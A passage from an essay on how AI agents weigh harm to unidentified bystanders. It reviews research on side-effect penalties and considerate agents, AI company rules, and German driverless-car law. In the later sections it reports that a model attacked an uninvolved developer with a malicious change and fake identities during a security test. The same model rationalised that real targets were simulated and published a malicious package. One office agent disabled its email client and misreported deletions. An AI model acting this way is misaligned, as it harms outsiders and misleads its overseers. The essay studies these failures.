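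Researchers have since applied the same ideas to language models, whose developers train them partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) finds that averaging those judgements systematically underserves minorities. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) shows that training for the least satisfied group instead gives a minority worse results as its share of the data shrinks, and proposes learning what the groups have in common from everyone's judgements. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) needs no group labels because it infers the spread of opinion from the comparisons themselves. *DARC* (2026) does not change training and applies the chi-squared objective when the model picks an answer. These methods can protect anonymous people who judged the answers, but a bystander whose files an agent is about to delete has usually not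 judged any.

### Charging an agent for what it changes

A robot told to cross a room may break a vase because nobody mentioned the vase in its instructions. Researchers call this a side effect. It affects anyone who wanted to use the vase later, even though the robot doesn't know who they are.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent some extra goals alongside its task and penalise it for changing how well it could pursue them. The goals can be random. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could do at goal *i* from now on if it took action *a* in situation *s*, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises:

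*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

*R* is the reward for the task, and a larger λ makes the agent more cautious. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the goals. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that gained ability by disabling its own off switch would be harder to correct.

Turner and colleagues tested this method, attainable utility preservation, in five small grid worlds. In one of them, a person paces across the agent's path, and an ordinary agent walks into them. The full version of the method avoided the side effect in all five worlds. An earlier method called relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making situations impossible to reach, did so in only three. As few as five random goals were enough to make the agent cautious, and it avoided the pacing person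 even though no goal mentioned people.

But the formula measures only what the agent can do. Deleting folder 17 barely affects the server agent's abilities unless one of its extra goals happens to involve that folder. The formula therefore protects Ann only when harming her would also affect the agent's abilities.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes rewarding an agent for the tasks it could still complete after the present one. By itself, this reward gives the agent a reason to interfere with people. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because an eaten dish is no use for future tasks. The paper corrects this by rewarding the agent only for tasks that would also have been possible if it had done nothing.

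With that correction and an exact calculation, the agent left the sushi alone and caused no side effects in the three other worlds small enough to compute. The exact method ran out of memory in the largest world, so the agent used an approximation there and caused an average of 1.04 side effects per attempt, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing gives it something like the deontologist's distinction between doing harm and allowing it. If a disk failure tonight is going to destroy someone's files anyway, the agent loses no reward by letting it happen. But this is weaker than a constraint, because a valuable enough task can outweigh the reward lost by doing harm. The customer's claim to the sushi also makes no difference. The agent leaves the dish alone because it would have disappeared anyway,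 whoever had paid for it.

Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted Turner's penalty for language-model agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replaced the random goals with scores from several overseers and report fewer ethical violations in text-based games.

### Rewarding an agent for what others could still do

A robot chef in a shared student kitchen doesn't know who will cook next, but it can leave some milk and avoid contaminating the food with allergens. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* to explain a method from their earlier work. Unlike the side-effect penalties, the method takes account of what *other* people could do.

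The original version, in *Be Considerate*, by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), leaves the agent's reward as it was until the task ends, apart from a weight α₁. When the task ends in situation *s*′, the agent receives:

α₁ × *r*₁ + γ × α₂ × Σ *P*(*V*) × *V*(*s*′)

Here *r*₁ is the ordinary reward for the last step. Each *V* describes how well some possible person could do starting from *s*′, and *P*(*V*) is the probability that this description is correct. The factor γ slightly discounts the future. The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients", which set how much weight the agent gives to its own task and to others. The agent doesn't need to know how many people there are, so forty descriptions could be of forty different people or forty guesses about one person.

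The formula fits the forty old folders because exactly one is in use and nobody knows which. Let each *V* describe a person who needs a different folder, and give each a probability of 1/40. Deleting all forty saves the manager two days and delays whoever needs the active one by twenty. If α₁ and γ are both 1, deletion scores 2 − 20α₂, so the agent spares the folders if α₂ is above 0.1. Setiya's specificity principle doesn't settle how far an agent may discount a stranger's loss, but a developer who uses this formula has to choose a value for α₂.

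Alamdari and colleagues also describe other ways of combining the possible people's values, and these methods correspond closely to the moral rules for the 100-user server. The table gives the value each method adds, assuming every user has a 1 in 100 chance of losing 60 hours under Fast.

| What counts at the end of the task | Safe | Fast | Choice | Closest moral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average over all the possibilities | −1 | −0.6 | Fast | Greatest expected total welfare |
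| The lowest expected value for any user | −1 | −0.6 | Fast | Smallest worst prospect |
| The lowest value that has any chance of being correct | −1 | −60 | Safe | Maximin |

The last version protects the victim but ignores probability, so a one in a million chance that somebody needs a folder would count as much as a certainty. In a further variant, the agent loses reward for making things worse than they were at the start but gains none for making them better. This variant could still allow harm, because a single *V* may combine several people's interests, and the agent could then offset hurting one person by helping another.

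The main test used Craft-World, a grid where two agents must each build a box and there is only one key to the factory. Agents lose a point for each step. When the first agent gave no weight to the second, it kept the key and scored −24, while the second scored −123. Once α₂ was above about 0.011, the first agent returned the key, which lowered its score by one point and raised the second agent's to −33. The total improved from −147 to −58. Above α₂ = 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which lowered its own score by eight more points, raised the second agent's by eight, and left the total unchanged.

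The results show that even a little consideration can achieve a lot when helping requires little of the agent, but not that the method works for people the agent can't identify. The first agent had exactly one companion, whose goal was known. Alamdari and colleagues say they haven't worked out how to obtain a realistic distribution of possible people, or how to compare rewards that different people measure on different scales. An agent may also have a reason never to finish its task, since it is penalized for what it has done to others only at the end.

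### Helping one user at a bystander's expense

The main recent follow-up, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), considers assistants that serve one person in a shared space. It measures a bystander's empowerment, roughly how much the bystander's own actions affect what happens next. Earlier side-effect measures can miss a loss of empowerment. For example, if a manager's assistant keeps booking all the good meeting rooms, the rooms still exist and colleagues may still end up in them, but only when the assistant happens to leave one free.

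Yang and colleagues generated 400 small grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moved boxes out of the user's way. They trained assistants with two different objectives and four levels of ability. Assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps left the bystander with less control in 96 per cent of the worlds if they inferred the user's goal and worked towards it, and in 27 per cent if they tried to increase the user's control generally. These were the highest and lowest rates for any combination of objective and ability. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistants that inferred the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as noise.

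They compared the trained assistant with one that acts at random. In one world, the bystander starts out trapped behind a box. The trained assistant never moves the box because doing so wouldn't help the user, but a random assistant sometimes moves it by chance. Their figures therefore count a failure to rescue as disempowerment, which Krakovna and colleagues' comparison with inaction would not do.

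Rewarding the assistant equally for the user's and the bystander's control helped in some cases. In 106 worlds where an assistant serving only the user disempowered the bystander, the joint objective increased the bystander's control in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. These gains came with significantly lower reward for the user. The method also requires the assistant to know what each bystander is able to do, which is difficult when it can't identify them.

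### Agents with explicit moral rules

Instead of adjusting a reward, a designer can write moral rules directly into an agent's planning. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, did this for a simulated rescue vehicle. A user tells it to save one of five victims, and it may come across others on the way. A "utilitarian" agent makes a detour whenever that raises a score based mainly on how many victims are safe, on board or dead. A "deontic" agent sticks to its assignment and avoids hazard zones. A "dutiful" agent makes a detour to a victim *v* only if three conditions hold:

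- the detour to *v* breaks no rule;
- the agent can still save the assigned victim in time;
- picking up *v* raises the score.

On 1,000 random maps, the dutiful agent saved its assigned victim 81.2 per cent of the time and the deontic agent 81.3 per cent. An agent with no moral rules did so 72.6 per cent of the time, because crossing hazard zones used up time. When the researchers removed that delay, it saved its assigned victim every time. An agent that had the dutiful agent's other rules but could abandon its assignment then saved the assigned victim 50.7 per cent of the time and an average of 1.361 victims in all. The dutiful agent saved its assigned victim 81.1 per cent of the time and an average of 1.540 victims in all.

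The second condition works like loyalty to a principal, giving the assigned victim priority over any stranger. The rules can cover a stranger whose name nobody knows, because *v* needs only a location, but by Daniels's minimal standard a victim with a location is already identified. The rules can't represent "somebody is in one of these forty rooms". The agent considers a detour only when a waiting victim is within five cells, and its next step is to go to that victim's position. The score would be easy to adapt, since it counts deaths without naming anybody and could use an expected number instead, but the conditions that trigger a detour would need rewriting.

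The ban on hazard zones restricts where the vehicle goes, so it can apply even when there is no victim. A server agent could have a similar rule against deleting any folder that has no second copy. That rule would protect Ann without using probabilities or designators, though it would also protect the thirty-nine folders that nobody needs.

All these systems would need a further change to take consent into account. Suppose two users each lose a month's work, but only one had agreed to the risk. Robust training, the side-effect penalties and the caring coefficients all treat the two alike because their losses are equal. A designer could add a record of what each person has agreed to and forbid the agent to go beyond it. For a folder with no known owner, that record would be empty, and the designer would still have to decide what the agent may do.

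## What do present AI systems and their rules do about unidentified people?

The companies behind the best-known language models have long prose documents that describe how their models should treat other people, and they also use these documents in training. Few developers publish anything as exact as a caring coefficient. The documents contain a lot about strangers, but it can be hard to tell which decision rule they imply.

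### One reply for everyone who might have asked

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from everyone else its work affects. Claude is meant to behave like an exemplary professional, which includes "not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf". This rule protects third parties whether or not Claude can identify them.

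Claude usually can't check who is writing to it, and many different people send it the same words. The constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and asking "what response policy would be best overall". Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, but it can grant requests that could do very little harm even if most of the senders mean badly.

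Suppose a thousand people ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The answer is worth 1 point to each of the 999 who want to avoid an accident, but the other person uses it to hurt somebody. Under the rule of greatest expected total welfare, answering is the better policy if the harm is below 999 points. The victim is a statistical person whose loss this rule counts in full. An assistant that considered each conversation separately and ignored any risk below 1 per cent would never count that loss.

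Ex ante Pareto doesn't support the policy, because people who never use a chatbot bear some of the risk and get none of the benefit. They are in the same position as Thomson's Beam Fitters. The result also depends on who the imagined thousand users are. If a hospital tells Claude that all its users are nurses, the estimated share of poisoners falls and more answers become acceptable, so whoever describes the users has some influence over how much the victim counts.

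The constitution calls for special caution when an agent is about to delete something, and says the moment just before a destructive action is usually the best time to stop and ask a human. It also lists factors to weigh, such as how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it affects and whether they consented. None of these factors depends on knowing who the people are. But the constitution doesn't assign them weights, so an agent that followed it carefully could still choose either Safe or Fast on the 100-user server.

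OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values in October 2026. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and harm minimisation is one of the other four. Putting faithfulness first resembles loyalty to a principal, within limits that OpenAI sets. Harm minimisation is harder to classify, because it could mean the smallest expected total, which favours Fast, or the smallest loss that anybody actually suffers, which favours Safe. A 2025 version had more practical advice for someone in Ann's position. One section told agents to control the side effects of their actions and to tell the user about them, though telling the user would still leave Ann uninformed.

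### Cars that must not compare people

German rules for self-driving cars are more explicit about choices between lives. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry said that in an unavoidable accident, software must not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition, and nobody may offset one victim against another. But the commission thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable.

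Those two positions seem to conflict, but the commission reconciled them with an argument very like ex ante Pareto. It argued that if the programming lowers every road user's risk equally, it was also in the interest of the people it later sacrifices, as long as nobody could yet identify them. The commission compared this to vaccination. It still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several in an actual emergency, and it admitted that its members did not fully agree.

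I doubt that the programming can be acceptable if the resulting swerve is wrong, because a car in an emergency only does what its programmers decided months earlier. Kowalczyk's agents, by contrast, can still change their minds at one o'clock. The commission also says that people who create the risks of driving must not sacrifice people who have no part in them. That claim is easier to defend, because a policy of swerving onto pavements would not lower everyone's risk equally.

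Parliament put part of this into the Road Traffic Act in 2021. The Act requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh them by personal features. A car that detects a child on one side and a pensioner on the other must therefore decide as if it couldn't tell who was on either side. The statute gives every life the same weight, but a manufacturer can't infer from that whether five lives outweigh one.

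A ban on weighing personal features still allows developers to measure them. If a car's sensors detect people in wheelchairs later than other pedestrians, those people face a higher risk, even though the software never compares one person with another. The manufacturer will find this out only if somebody records who was in a wheelchair during testing, just as the clinic needed to know which patients had no phone.

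### A developer who had nothing to do with the test

In July 2026, a model harmed, or tried to harm, someone its instructions gave it no reason to involve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could break into simulated computer networks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, it deliberately makes the conditions of such tests permissive by giving models internet access and switching off some safety filters.

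In a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 failed to reach its target by the permitted means, then tried to get in through a software project on the public internet. The developer who maintained the project had no connection with the test. The model submitted a malicious change and used invented identities to pressure the developer to accept it. Nobody approved the change, and AISI found no real harm.

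XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. It was used in 43 of the runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine in which it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

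The developer was an identified person by almost any standard, since Mythos 5 had found the account, read the profile and written to its owner. But it apparently didn't recognize that the developer was a real person, because it described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. This raises the question of whether it would have stopped if it had known the developer was real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the episode without an internet connection. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working record with a summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to sixteen statements indicating that the maintainer was a real human unrelated to the test or that the internet connection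 was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program generated plausible responses to its commands, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

Adding about four of the statements was enough to make Mythos 5 answer, more often than not, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all sixteen, though, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. So small a sample can't rule out that it would have stopped about one time in ten. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

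An order worked where sixteen pieces of evidence about a human being did not. The researchers didn't test the order alone, so it may have worked only because the evidence was there too. Still, the result casts doubt on plans to protect strangers by giving an agent better information about them, and supports constraints on what the agent may touch.

All these runs also began after a lot of preparation, when the model was about to submit the change. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising the harm early made attacks less common, but that models almost never stopped once they had begun. An agent that learns halfway through a task whom it is hurting may be the least likely to act on that knowledge.

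On Kiesewetter's view, Mythos 5 couldn't escape an obligation by concluding that the maintainer was fictional, because its own summary contained evidence that the maintainer was real. Objectivists and perspectivists would agree that the attack was wrong, even if they disagree about Jill.

### Bad reasons for thinking that nobody is there

When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons that didn't support its answer. In 90 per cent of its answers it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also use. In 49 per cent it cited an open invitation to contribute. In 17 per cent it assumed that the exercise had authorised the attack, and argued that the target couldn't be an outsider because a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on one.

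Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen such arguments, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They had no access to Anthropic's training data, so this remains a hypothesis. Greater ability doesn't seem to prevent the problem, because Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did.

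The models often didn't consider harm to real people or systems. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which it attacked contained explicit reasoning about such harm.

AISI also built 100 simulated exercises with different stories to see how common the behaviour was. Each exercise had a permitted target, and the researchers recorded how often the eight models they tested tried to deliver harmful code to somebody outside that target.

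| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 per cent | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 per cent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 per cent | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 per cent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 per cent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 per cent | Out of scope or harmful |
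| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 per cent | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 per cent | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a clean record, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model that reasoned the same way could do worse. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

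The later Claude models look much better, but it isn't clear why. Mythos 5 wondered whether its alignment was being tested in only 2 per cent of runs, while the later models did this much more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects that researchers are watching may not protect a stranger when it thinks they aren't. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic attributes some of the improvement to better training, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved better because they suspected a test.

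Anthropic's own replays support the finding about Mythos 5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Anthropic adds that the safeguards on its general-release models, which AISI's test had disabled, would have flagged the behaviour. But The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* also quotes the company as saying that the underlying failures are "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents".

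An earlier case involved people whom the model couldn't have named. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. In one of the four, according to Kumari, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. A security company was among those who installed it, and the model then reached the company's database. Lewinsohn's rule would give that company a claim, because the package endangered anyone who installed it and the company was in that position.

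The model's mistake was more excusable here because the people running the exercise had told it something false. But Anthropic found that it kept treating its surroundings as simulated despite evidence that they were real. The company says it has notified all the affected parties. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents but did not include the transcripts containing the fourth, so a developer can easily overlook people its models have affected.

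### Acting when the person may not exist

An agent will often be right to suspect that the people its actions seem to affect aren't real. Developers test their models in simulated offices with fictional colleagues, and the server agent's folder 17 may belong to one of them. As with Zameska's closed box, the sensible starting point is to multiply the harm by the probability that somebody is there.

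Suppose the deletion would save the manager two days but set Ann back twenty days if she exists. If the probability that she exists is *p*, her expected loss is 20*p* days. That is less than the two days saved only if *p* is below 0.1, so the agent would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that she is fictional.

That assumes the manager is real either way. If the agent instead suspects that the whole server is a simulation, the manager's two days are real only if Ann's twenty are. Deletion then has an expected value of *p* × (2 − 20), or −18*p*, which is negative for any *p* above zero. The suspicion therefore gives the agent no reason to delete, since very little is at stake if the server is fake and deletion does more harm than good if it's real.

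Designers of simulated security exercises want to see what a model can do, and a model that refuses to attack anything will look less capable than it is. The designers can solve this by listing what the model may attack. A model that kept to the list would show its abilities on the permitted targets and leave everyone else alone, without having to guess who is real. AISI found that models attacked out-of-scope targets even in exercises that GPT-6 Astra correctly recognised as simulated. Those attacks endangered nobody, but they broke the instructions.

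The calculation also needs an unbiased estimate of *p*, and AISI's findings suggest that a model may not supply one. Suppose the agent estimates a 5 per cent chance that Ann is real. Her expected loss is then one day, less than the two days the manager gains, so the agent deletes the folder. But if people turn out to be real in 30 per cent of the cases where the agent estimates 5 per cent, her true expected loss is six days. If an agent's estimates drift towards whatever lets it finish its task, it shouldn't be allowed to use them to discount harm to people who may be real.

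A safer default is to treat people as real until someone with authority over the exercise confirms otherwise. Agents would then sometimes waste effort on fictional colleagues, but that seems a minor problem. Models do sometimes make the opposite mistake in ordinary work, taking real situations for simulated ones. Järviniemi and colleagues mention that OpenAI found its models saying they might be in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic from actual use. AISI accordingly advises evaluators to count harmful behaviour as evidence of a failure even when the model says it knows its surroundings are fake.

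The same habit could weaken oversight. In one of the earlier incidents, the program Anthropic uses to review transcripts would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning made it seem acceptable. A reviewer checking for harm to third parties should look at what the agent accessed or changed before reading its justification.

### Who else uses the mailbox?

Security exercises are unusual because they ask a model to attack something. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents closer to office assistants, each with email accounts, long-term memory and control of its own virtual machine. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Four agents ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

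Shapira and colleagues describe an agent that faced a conflict over keeping some information confidential. It had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email client without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. The researchers classify this as a "disproportionate response". The agents they studied sometimes reported having deleted confidential material that was still accessible.

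A mailbox has more users than the two people in a dispute about it. The agent's owner relied on it, and so did anyone who might write to it and expect an answer. None of these people appeared in the request, and the agent could have noticed them only by asking what else the email client was used for. This resembles taking down every evaluation on a server to end one. In both cases the agent knew who was giving the instruction and what was to be removed, but not who depended on it.

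The study was designed to cause failures, not to measure how often this happens. The researchers also describe attempts that didn't work, such as one in which an agent refused to help forge an email. They place their agents at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, where a system can carry out defined tasks but can't reliably tell when to hand over to a human. That diagnosis fits the server agent rather well, since knowing when a deletion is too consequential to decide alone is a level 3 skill.

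An agent that lacks the skill needs other safeguards, and outsiders need some way to use them. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public sources and found that effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 and partly visible in another 15. Only one source clearly described a way for people to challenge an action. It was about the design of contestable AI in general and was not among the sample's 46 research papers. Developers evidently know that their agents affect other people, but they seldom explain how those people would find out.

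The audit is limited because one person did the main coding and it used sources chosen for their technical detail. But any complaints procedure missing from those sources would be of little use to outsiders who can't find it.

An affected outsider needs fairly little. Shi and DiFranzo suggest a record of the action that involved them, the authority the agent claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a way to get it corrected. For folder 17, this would fit in a short note left where the folder used to be, with a reference number and an address to write to. The agent could leave the note without knowing who Ann is. The note would also avoid exposing the private work of everyone else on the server, which fuller records can do.

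### Do models favour people they can identify?

Evidence that people favour identified victims over unidentified ones (the identifiable victim effect) is weak, but a language model could still have learned this preference from fund-raising letters and newspaper appeals, which often name individual children. Training could instead have pushed it towards deciding by the number of people affected. Both ideas are guesses that need testing.

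The AISI replays are only indirect evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking as added statements made it clearer that the maintainer was a particular human being, so identification didn't protect this person from this model. We can't conclude more than that, because the model attacked in nearly every run even without the statements, which left little room for the rate to rise, and the researchers never compared the maintainer with an unnamed victim.

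In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several chat models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas that set a better overall result against a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, meaning a preference for doing nothing even when that led to more harm.

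The omission bias appeared again in a second experiment, with 474 people. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. Everyday dilemmas adapted from an internet forum produced the same pattern. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after companies had tuned them for conversation, and traced both biases to the tuning.

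Omission bias would matter a good deal for people who can't be identified, because inaction harms many of them. The faulty disk will destroy somebody's files tonight if the server agent does nothing, but no particular user is in a position to object beforehand. A model that also tends to answer "no" might do so both when the manager asks whether to replace the disk and when the manager asks whether to leave it alone, so its advice would depend on how the question was worded.

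These results describe the advice that models gave in 2024 and 2025, and advice is a poor guide to how a model will act. Like the chat models that preferred to do nothing, Mythos 5 gave cautious answers when researchers asked for its opinion of the attack, but it did a great deal when it had a task to finish.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether an AI agent takes more care over an identified person than over an unidentified one. Researchers could build one without much difficulty by giving an agent three versions of the same nearly full disk. In the first, folder 17 has Ann's name on it. In the second, it has only the number. In the third, a random fault will determine the victim after the agent has acted. The first two versions would test the effect of a name. The last two would repeat Small and Loewenstein's comparison between losers who have already been determined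 and losers who haven't. If the expected loss is the same in all three, a difference in how often the agent deletes, asks or makes a backup would show that identification affects its behavior. Researchers should count those actions rather than rely on what the model says about how much it cares.
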